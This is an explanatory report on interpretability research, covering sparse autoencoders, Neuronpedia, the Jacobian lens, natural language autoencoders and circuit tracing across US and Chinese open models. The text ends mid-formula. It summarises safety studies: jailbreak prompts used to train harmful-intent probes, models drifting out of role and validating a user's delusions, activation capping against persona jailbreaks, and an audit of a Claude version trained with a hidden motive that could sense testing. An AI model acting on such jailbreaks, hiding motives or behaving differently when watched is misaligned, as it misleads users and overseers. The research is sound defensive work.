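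In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts. They trained two kinds of probe on activations from Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, while an SAE probe takes a weighted sum of the strengths of one or a few features. The team thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that depends on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

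The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts. It disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. It also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words they contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating a text in capitals.

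The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

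SAE features did help the team with one task, finding irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, such as whether they ended in brackets, which the team then removed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that simpler methods could also find such problems. It also reports that SAE probes sometimes beat other probes on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of other probes gave no consistent improvement. The researchers explained in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare them with.

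Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with Google DeepMind's reading of its experiment. Marks thinks even a perfect SAE might not yield a probe that works better on new prompts. The result therefore shows whether classifiers improve when they rely on a few concepts, not whether SAEs find good concepts. Marks would rather test whether a person can read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues used this method to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed.

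A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that the probing experiment was only one reason for its change of view. SAEs had also done badly at other tasks, such as making a model forget something, and the few successes looked narrow. The researcher argued that useful applications should not be so hard to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. This argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on whether probing was a fair test.

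Smith and colleagues announced that the team would put less effort into basic SAE research, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. In December 2025, the team explained a wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely and would judge its work by concrete tasks related to safety. It also admitted "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 SAE research, saying it had spent months improving reconstruction scores without learning what better scores were useful for. One reader objected that the most important scientific discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses.

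Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month. The team had never called SAEs useless, and it still valued them for exploring puzzling behaviour and suggesting hypotheses that researchers could test by other means. By then, many outside researchers were using SAEs and transcoders to trace computations.

Sharing SAEs makes them more practical for that kind of exploration. One of the team's complaints was that SAEs take a lot of resources to train before anyone can use them, but once someone has published a suite, other researchers can skip the training. A student in Shanghai or Boston can look up a model's features in a few minutes, so the features are worth having even if they only occasionally suggest a good idea.

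The Qwen team published its suite after these results and proposed uses that don't require SAEs to outperform a probe. One is finding redundant questions in AI benchmarks. A program lists the features that each question activates at its last token, and questions with nearly the same features may well test the same skill. For example, the team pairs a maths problem about spools of thread with one about socks, since both ask for a share as a percentage. The team also uses features in training its models.

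### Whether SAEs are good for steering

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, is a benchmark for comparing methods of steering a model to express a given concept. Its examples are answers that a language model wrote to the same instructions with and without the concept. Wu and colleagues found that even simple methods steered better than SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison underrated SAEs. They used labelled examples to choose and label the features again. With the new choices, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that changes a model's behaviour by training a small set of additional weights. The dictionaries seem to have already contained the right features, which the earlier procedure had failed to pick.

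Bad labels are an old problem. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well under an automatic scoring method, although the feature does not activate on most uses of the word. Steering with this feature would probably not affect every kind of stopping.

The Danish result, however, required labelled examples. SAEs appealed to researchers partly because they find concepts without such examples, and anyone who already has them can compute a steering direction directly, as *EasyEdit2* does. The Qwen team also often needs examples to choose a feature. Its contrastive method compares each feature's average strength on texts with and without some property, then steers with the features that differ most. Unlike a direction computed from scratch, each of these features comes with a record of the texts that activate it.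 In another of the team's examples, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese made a Qwen3 model continue a modern story in the classical style.

### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Another objection is that researchers may not need a dictionary. Arora and colleagues (2026) argued that researchers can describe a model's computations using its own neurons, with about as few active units as SAEs need. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the 2020 circuits paper, went further and argued that people can read most neurons directly. Part of Cammarata's evidence came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

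If Cammarata is right, SAE suites matter less to the exchange between the two countries and open weights matter more, because neurons are part of the model. Anyone who downloads Qwen's weights has every neuron and the exact computation that activates it, with no reconstruction error. The neurons would still need descriptions, but a team could write and publish those without training an SAE.

There are good reasons to keep using the dictionaries for now. Even when few neurons are active, each one may have more than one meaning, and in Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments transcoders were still much better at picking out narrow concepts. A dictionary would probably work better for finding a narrow topic, though neurons might be enough for a broad one.

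Neurons also exist only inside the MLP blocks, and there is no particular reason to expect a single entry in the residual stream to represent one concept. All 544 of Qwen-Scope's SAEs are trained on the residual stream, so even a complete catalogue of Qwen's neurons would not directly replace them.

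## Neuronpedia, the shared website for browsing features

Neuronpedia began as a catalogue of neurons and has returned to neurons after nearly three years spent mostly on SAEs. On 9 November 2026, it announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

### From a labelling game to a research platform

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. He then built a game around it, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players described what a neuron responded to, and a language model scored their descriptions. Lin recalled in 2025 that players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

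Lin had hoped to use these explanations to train models that could explain neurons, but came to think the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024 Lin closed the game and rebuilt the site for SAE researchers. Joseph Bloom, who helped write SAELens, advised on the site's direction. *Announcing Neuronpedia* reports a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work.

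Before the site's code became open source in March 2025, Lin's small team had to build the display for every new kind of research, which limited how many groups it could work with. Researchers can now write their own displays and submit them to the main site. They can also run a private copy of Neuronpedia with their own models and data, so a team in Shanghai could use the whole interface without uploading anything to an American server.

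Decode takes donations for the site through Ashgro Inc, a fiscal sponsor (an organisation that handles money for projects without their own charity). The funders listed on Neuronpedia's front page include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Anthropic and Manifund. None of the named funders is Chinese, though the list ends with "and others".

### From an upload to a public page

A team that wants its SAEs on the site fills in a short form, and Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs* promises a reply within 72 hours. The instructions describe the rest of the process as "somewhat manual".

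A program first collects examples of each feature. It runs a large sample of text through the model, and the SAE turns every activation into feature strengths. For one transcoder on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the sample was 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each (about 2.1 million tokens) from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. The program keeps the passages in which each feature is strongest. It also records the feature's density, the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The SAEDashboard tool does this for any SAE in the SAELens library, according to its PyPI page. Its developers adapted it from software by Callum McDougall and originally wanted to reproduce Anthropic's displays.

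The program then calculates how much the feature directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. A model scores these tokens by multiplying its final activation by a table of weights, and the program applies the same table to the feature's direction alone. The cooking feature from the earlier example has the direction (1, 0, 1, 0). If the table's weights are (2, 0, 1, 0) for "oven" and (−1, 1, 0, 2) for "tax", the feature's score is 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3 for "oven" and −1 for "tax". The page lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This calculation ignores what later layers do with the feature, so it is more reliable for features near the end of a model than for those in the middle.

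Next, another language model writes a label, a step called automatic interpretation, or auto-interp. The transcoder on Qwen3-4B has 163,840 features in a single layer, too many for people to read. Neuronpedia's original method, *oai_token-act-pair*, adapts a 2023 procedure from OpenAI. It gives the labelling model a list of tokens with the feature's strength on each. The method from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, instead puts double angle brackets around the strongest tokens in an ordinary passage. Neuronpedia's own method, *np_max-act-logits*, shows the labelling model 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token itself, and the ten output words the feature promotes most.

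Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, explained why the older method was not enough. The older method described one feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B as a mix of locations, political words and code. The feature's output words were all cities, and the new method labelled it "cities". Another feature was strongest just before the number 8. Even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the older method produced only "citation numbers", because it used the tokens where the feature was active and not the ones that came next. The output words didn't help either, but the new method also lists the tokens that follow each peak, and it produced the label "say 8". Lin warned that the new method might miss subtle patterns spread over longer passages.

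Some labels also receive a score of up to 100. In OpenAI's procedure, a second language model is given only the label and a passage, and predicts how active the neuron is at each token. The score measures how closely these predictions match the neuron's actual activity. *Automated Interpretability*, a summary from David Bau's lab at Northeastern, reports that these scores were generally low and fell further in deeper layers.

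Lin and Chanin (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that scoring costs even more than labelling. They tried a cheaper approach that uses two Anthropic models, one to translate activations into English and the other to translate the English back. When they gave the first model an SAE feature instead of an activation, it sometimes produced a reasonable label. They could then score the feature's existing label by how closely it matched this translation. They said these scores worked "okay", but called the experiment "super unscientific" and could not explain why it worked. The first model can also invent things.

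The finished page has its own address, which a researcher can cite or send to a colleague. Visitors can type in text to see where the feature is active, vote on labels, write their own or ask another language model for a new one. Programs can fetch the same data through the site's API, which was receiving a record 100,000 requests a day by June 2025. Teams can also download a whole dictionary's activations and explanations and analyse them offline.

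### Two pages for Qwen features

The page for the feature labelled *say "replace"* lists it as number 16198 in layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B, which is the last layer because numbering starts at zero. The name of the set shows that it belongs to OpenMOSS's Llama Scope 2 and comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 features, with 64 active at a time. These features describe the output of attention, not of an MLP block.

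The ten tokens the feature promotes most all fit its label. The tokens it suppresses include the Chinese character for a waterfall, the name Derrick and scraps of code, which have nothing obvious in common. So the label seems right, at least for the feature's effect on the output, which only the last layer's MLP block can still change.

Neuronpedia gives the feature's density as 0.384%, or about one token in 260. Words for replacing are much rarer than that in ordinary text, so the feature is probably also active, perhaps weakly, in many places the label doesn't cover. The page lists both the labelling method and the labelling model as "unknown".

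Another page shows a feature in layer 19 of Qwen3-4B with the label "website navigation", written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B* credits the transcoder to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who also built a circuit-tracing library as research fellows at Anthropic. The feature's output words include "horns", "Douglas" and "ASAP", which don't support the label. The label could still be right, because many layers follow layer 19 and a feature could recognise website menus without favouring any particular next word. The labelling method gave Gemini only passages and peak tokens, not these output words. The feature's density is 0.008%, which is only about 170 active tokens if the program measured it on the 2.1 million tokens from the Pile.

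One of the tokens this feature favours appears on the page as "æİī", the model's internal symbols for the three bytes of 掉, a common Chinese character meaning "drop" or "off". Someone who reads Chinese would understand the character but not the symbols. The page shows a Korean token in the same way, while OpenMOSS's page displays Chinese normally.

### How automatic labels go wrong

The labelling model's output can go onto the site unchecked. For one feature, Neuronpedia displays more than 200 words of the model's working notes in place of a label. The notes give "what does" as a possible label, describe it as two words long and wrongly state that this "falls within 3-20 words". They then list several alternatives and end without a final choice.

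Labels also depend on which model writes them. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the first neuron of GPT-2 Small responds to personal names or locations. GPT-5, using the same method, wrote that it responds to mentions of a particular basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals. Neuronpedia shows no score for either label. Both could be partly right, since a single label cannot describe a polysemantic neuron well. *NeuronScope* (2026) tries to solve this problem by having several AI agents explain the neuron, starting with broad hypotheses drawn from the passages that activate it most strongly.

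The quality of the labels also depends on the sample text. When Neuronpedia added an OpenAI model trained only on Python code, the usual methods produced labels such as "snippets of code". Lin and colleagues had to write a new labelling method and simplify the sample code to get labels like "for loop and its iterable". Chinese models may have a similar problem. A sample of 2.1 million tokens of mostly English text would contain few good examples for a Qwen feature that represents classical Chinese, and the labelling model might describe whatever happened to activate the feature there.

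Neuronpedia has two main ways to search for features. One compares a query with the features' labels, so a bad label makes a feature hard to find. The other runs the user's text through the model and lists the most active features, which requires a live copy of the model. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* page lists the live model as unavailable, so users looking for a concept in that model have to rely on the labels.

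### Counting the models and releases

On 28 November 2026, Neuronpedia's front page listed 40 models, 13 of them from Chinese developers. This count uses model identifiers, because two different Gemma 4 models have the same display name on the page, and assigns each model to the developer named beside it. The second column combines the base and chat versions of a model when the page lists both.

| Developer | Entries | With base and chat versions combined |
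|---|---|---|
| Google | 18 | 11 |
| Alibaba | 12 | 12 |
| Meta | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |
| EleutherAI | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 32 |

Chinese models are therefore about a third of the entries, or 41% if versions of the same model are counted as one. By the second count, Alibaba has one more model than Google. The non-Chinese models all come from American organisations, if Google DeepMind counts as American because of its owner. The list leaves out DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, although the site displays OpenMOSS's SAEs for it. Adding it under DeepSeek would make 14 of the 41 entries Chinese.

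The Chinese share of the research is smaller. The page lists 35 releases, which are sets of SAEs, tools or other results. It credits four to Chinese institutions (three to OpenMOSS at Fudan and one to Alibaba), 13 to American institutions, and one to Apollo Research, a British organisation. The American count again includes Google DeepMind, and five of the 13 come from Anthropic and its fellows. Chinese institutions have four of the 18 releases that name an institution. Of the other 17, 15 name only individuals and two are anonymous because the papers were under peer review. These are unclassified because a researcher's name doesn't show where the work took place.

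Much of the site's material on Chinese models comes from people outside the companies that built them. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced 14 SAEs, nine of them for Qwen models. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, trained only three of those nine. David Chanin and Adam Karvonen trained the other six, two of them with free computing from Modal, an American cloud company.

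A release can be a single SAE or a suite of hundreds, and the site may host only part of it. The three Alibaba SAEs on the site cover one layer in each of three models, a small fraction of the full *Qwen-Scope* suite. The front page also lags behind the rest of the site. In late November it still showed an August post as the latest, and its list of releases omitted *ICA Lens* (2026), a method for finding interpretable directions without training a dictionary, which the blog had announced on 9 November.

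The count doesn't show who uses the site. Visitors cannot browse each other's searches, and labels carry at most a username. For example, on a page for one of OpenMOSS's features in a Llama model, Neuronpedia shows that a user requested a label from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not where that user lives or works. Private copies are even harder to trace. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, counted 98 forks of Neuronpedia's code in April 2026 but did not list their countries, and that number excludes teams that download the code directly.

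## Why researchers study the other country's open-weight models

Interpretability researchers choose among downloadable models mostly for practical reasons, such as size, licence and which tools already support the model. The developer's nationality seems to matter much less.

### What makes a model useful to study

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They needed access to the models' internals, wanted a variety of families and sizes, and chose the largest models their computing budget allowed. A finding that appears in models from three companies is unlikely to come from a quirk in one company's training.

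Researchers can work out when a model learned something by studying its base version, from before it was trained to chat. Lu and colleagues did this to test whether a pattern they had found in chatbots was already there before chat training. They used Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, because Google and Meta had published the base versions, and left out Qwen 3 32B, because Alibaba had not.

The licence matters most to a team that wants to publish a modified model, such as a retrained version, because the team needs permission to distribute the model as well as run it. Recording activations only requires permission to run the model.

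Existing tools tend to steer researchers toward models that others have already studied. A team that picks a Qwen3 model can start from Alibaba's SAEs, a TransformerLens adapter and Neuronpedia's pages. Whatever the team then publishes makes the same model easier for the next group to study.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues worked through the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, two programmes that support AI safety research. They looked for a direction in a chatbot's activations that shows how closely the model is keeping to its default role as a helpful assistant.

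The researchers had each model play 275 characters, such as a jester, a consultant or a ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role. They repeated this with five versions of the instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. They discarded the answers that were out of character and averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get a vector for each character. In all three models, these vectors varied most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the default assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. The characters' positions along this direction had a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models. The models agreed less on the next two directions.

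The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction. It is the model's average activation when answering as itself, minus its average activation across the characters.

In simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. In one of these conversations, Qwen assured a user with worried relatives that the user was not losing touch with reality.

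To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for each activation's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points along v, and τ is the minimum for that measure. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v to h and raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) = 0, so h stays the same.

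The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of general ability. But the researchers chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same tests, so the method may work less well on new prompts. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) invite visitors to try to break Neuronpedia's public demonstration of the method on Llama.

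Lu and colleagues also used Chinese models as research tools. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote the conversation topics and played some of the simulated users. A small Qwen model converted the users' messages into vectors for analysis. DeepSeek-V3 judged which answers were harmful, and its judgments matched a human judge's 91.6% of the time on a sample of 200.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, on its closed Claude models and then released the code for use on open models. The lens translates an activation into a list of words the model is likely to output, either immediately or later.

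An older method, the logit lens, does this with the same shortcut that Neuronpedia uses to find a feature's output words. It ignores the later layers, so it works poorly in the earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the later layers. They make a tiny change to an activation at one layer and calculate how the final activations change, both at the same token and at every later one. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over 1,000 prompts to get one table, J, for each layer:

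J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(this layer, token t), for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result and apply the model's final table of weights, U:

token scores = U · norm(J h)

The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular prompt and keeps the general tendency to say a word.

One question in Neuronpedia's demonstration is how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer "eight", a model first has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In a hypothetical model, activations have two numbers, and the final table scores "spider" by the first and "eight" by the second. At a middle layer the activation is (1, 3), so the logit lens puts "eight" first. If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, J swaps them too, giving (3, 1), and the J-lens puts "spider" first.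 In the real demonstration, a Qwen model answers correctly and the lens puts "spiders" first.

Gurnee and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

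They then checked whether any other representation of the concept would have worked as well. They split the activations that a concept normally produces into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This is good evidence that the model uses what the lens finds when it reports what it is thinking of.

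Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude. Anthropic gave an advance draft to Neel Nanda and asked him for a public review. Nanda created TransformerLens and now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he reports that he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B. He considers the core claims confirmed, though the results were uneven. Swapping a concept had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported. The tests with other languages and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, either because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

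Using Qwen also led to a new finding. The lens can only show concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase in a few characters. On ambiguous sentences, such as lines of verse that could also be prose, the lens often showed 什么意思 ("what meaning") and similar phrases. Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the team steered it away from these tokens, it praised the egg's nutritional value. Nanda calls the finding preliminary. The team selected the printed examples by hand, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect, unlike steering against them. He suspects that English-language models have similar concepts, but that the lens misses them because no single English token expresses them.

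Neuronpedia soon offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, so most users don't need to compute their own. The site's demonstration covers Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in several sentences, so it can express ideas that don't fit into one token. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build each NLA from two modified copies of the model they are studying. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of an ordinary token and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

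Training starts with summaries that Claude wrote of many text passages, which teach the verbalizer to write readable English. After that, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the more useful ones more likely. A description is useful if the reconstructor gets close to the original from it. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

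FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71, leaving 29% of the error that guessing the mean would give. The training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

Anthropic used NLAs to audit a version of Claude that it had trained to have a hidden motive. According to Anthropic, an AI auditor with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data behind it. Auditors with other interpretability tools but no NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time. Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude thought it was being tested. It found them on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of the real conversations it examined.

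These descriptions can be wrong. In one case, an NLA produced a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighbouring tokens. They could check statements about the text by reading it, but there is no direct way to check a statement about what the model was thinking.

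Anthropic released its training code and finished NLAs for several open models. kitft's *NLA Models* lists NLAs for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Each NLA includes altered copies of the original company's model, so Anthropic depended on licences that allow people to share such copies. The Qwen NLA scores 0.752 on its training data, according to Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. Researchers without suitable hardware can use the Llama NLA and the larger Gemma one through Neuronpedia, which by default allows each user 120 requests an hour.

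### From Llama to Qwen

American models have been just as useful to Chinese researchers. OpenMOSS, for example, trained its SAEs on a Llama model and on DeepSeek's adaptation of one. Comparing an adapted model with its original can show what the extra training changed, just as comparing base and chat versions can. OpenMOSS later switched to Qwen for circuit tracing.

The group's change of model follows a wider shift. The American AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that Qwen replaced Llama as the default open model in 2025. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that use of Chinese models overtook that of American models in the summer of 2025. The gap has since widened.

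Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Google's models had 418 million in 2026 up to that point, and Meta's had 227 million. Downloads are a rough measure, since one program can add many by fetching a model every time it starts.

Qwen's lead is smaller when measured by derivatives, the modified versions that other people publish. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on the site, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models. Alibaba puts its own total above 300,000, perhaps because it includes other websites.

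Lambert toured China's leading AI labs in 2026 and discussed their use of open models in AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*. He gives cost as one reason for these labs' strength. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) points out that most of the computing behind a leading model goes into research and development, and much less into the final training run. When all the leading developers publish their models, as they do in China, each can presumably learn from the others' work and avoid repeating some of it. Lambert thinks this could let Chinese labs keep going longer than outsiders expect.

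The Chinese government also supports open weights. Scientific American describes them as part of a broader political message from China's leaders, including President Xi Jinping. Researchers get the models because releasing them suits Chinese companies and the government. The reasons for releasing them, including the savings and the politics, have little to do with interpretability and could change.

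Many companies avoid Chinese models even when they could run them on their own computers. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison quotes Lambert's explanation that the training data is secret, so customers can't be sure a model won't insert backdoors into the code it writes. Interpretability researchers face less risk because they can study a model on an isolated computer without using the code it writes. The possibility of a hidden backdoor also gives them another reason to examine its internals.

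The American supply may be recovering. In October 2026, in a post about Meta, Lambert announced on Interconnects that "US open weights are back!"

### Whether the findings hold for frontier models

Many of these studies are meant to make the most capable AI systems safer, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three models was among the most capable. None had a mixture-of-experts design, and the researchers turned off the mode in which Qwen reasons before answering. Many people now use mixture-of-experts models that reason before they answer.

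Some abilities may be too weak in a small model for researchers to find. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to concentrate on one thing, such as citrus fruit, while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens tended to detect the concept more often in larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 plans the rhyme at the end of a line of poetry, and its NLA describes the plan. Neuronpedia's team could not reproduce this with an NLA that Andy Xu trained for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, though that NLA worked surprisingly well for simple concepts.

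Models from the same company can differ too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's description to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the text back into an activation and substituted it for the original. Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently changed its rhyme, but Opus 4.6 did not. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because earlier work had already located the planning at the layer they used for Haiku. Adding the difference between the original and edited versions was more successful on Opus and worked about half the time.

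A fix for one model may also be unnecessary for another. Gemma 3 27B occasionally produces extremely large activations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the reward formula to reduce their influence. They kept the new formula even after they started scaling all activations to the same length, which removed the original problem. Informal tests suggest that returning to the old formula might make the descriptions better written, though training would be slower.

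The same broad patterns have turned up in very different models. The characters in *The Assistant Axis* lined up in much the same way in models from three companies, and the J-lens worked at least partly on both Claude and Qwen. NLAs for Claude, Gemma and Qwen models all reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The methods therefore seem to carry over better than the detailed findings. A result on Qwen is a good reason to try the same experiment on Claude or Gemini, but it can't replace that experiment.

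The J-lens also needs so little compute that researchers can try it on much larger open models. Nanda's team fitted one to a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using only four prompts and eight H200 processors. The results looked reasonable, though the team did not check them thoroughly. Nanda now wants to use the method on Gemini, Google's closed model, to help investigate why it behaves unexpectedly.

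## Circuit tracing: a method extended in turn by Fudan and Anthropic

An SAE or a lens shows what a model represents at one layer. Circuit tracing works across layers, estimating which features activated which later ones on a single prompt and how they led to the answer. OpenMOSS published an early form of the method in May 2024, and Anthropic published a more ambitious one in March 2025. Anthropic's graphs did not explain why attention heads attended to some tokens and not others, and both groups worked on this problem over the following year.

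### Transcoders and a linear GPT-2

MLP blocks make it hard to trace how one feature affects another. Each block contains a nonlinear step, so the effect of an input feature depends on what else is active. SAEs placed before and after the block identify the features on each side, but researchers can only approximate how the first set produces the second.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) of OpenMOSS got around this problem with transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder receives the MLP block's input, x, and learns to predict the block's output:

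f = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Df

The tables E and D are an encoder and a decoder, as in an SAE, and f is the list of feature strengths. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction ŷ and the block's real output, and a penalty keeps most features at zero.

The transcoder has a nonlinear step too, but all it does is switch some features off. The strength of any feature that stays on is a plain weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose an earlier feature s adds the direction D_s to the residual stream, and a later feature t responds to the pattern E_t. Then

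influence of s on t = a_s × (E_t · D_s)

where a_s is the activation of s. The part in brackets is a fixed number for each pair of features. If one feature strongly activates another in one sentence, an equally strong activation will push the other just as hard in the next sentence, although other features may cancel the push. The original MLP block offers no such fixed number.

Attention needs separate treatment. The 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues divides each head into a part that decides which tokens to attend to and a part that copies information from them. The copying is linear once the attention weights are known, so Ge and colleagues took the weights from the model's actual run and held them fixed. To explain the weights themselves, they broke down the score that a head gives each pair of tokens before it converts the scores into weights:

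score(i, j) = Σ_p Σ_q f_p(i) · M_pq · f_q(j)

Token i, the query, may attend to token j, the key. The sums run over the features p at the query and q at the key. For each head, M_pq is a fixed number that measures how well the two features match. A researcher can therefore list the pairs of features that contributed most to a score.

Ge and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Each dictionary had 24,576 features and took about 20 hours to train on one A100 GPU. One feature they examined is active inside square brackets. In a string such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", opening brackets strengthen it and closing brackets weaken it. At the "3", the opening-bracket feature contributed just over three times the final activation, but the closing bracket cancelled most of that. On average, about 84% of the opening brackets' contribution came through a single attention head.

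Another experiment refined an earlier finding about GPT-2. The model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", even when the first two names are swapped. Researchers had already traced this behaviour to particular attention heads, without distinguishing the two versions. Ge and colleagues found that the model used the same heads in both versions, but completely different features. It identified "Mary" as the name after "and" when "Mary" came second, but relied on a feature for the main person or object in a text when "Mary" came first.

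The full graph is too large to read, so the team worked backwards from the output and dropped weak features as it reached them. Effects that passed through a dropped feature then did not count towards the importance of earlier features. On 20 prompts from the Mary-and-John task, this preserved more of the output score than dropping weak features at the end, when both methods kept the same number of features.

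All these results come from a very small model, and the detailed explanations cover only a few examples. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit they find on one input may not apply to others.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to trace an 18-layer test model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic sold to customers. They designed their graphs around a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a^k is the list of feature activations at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

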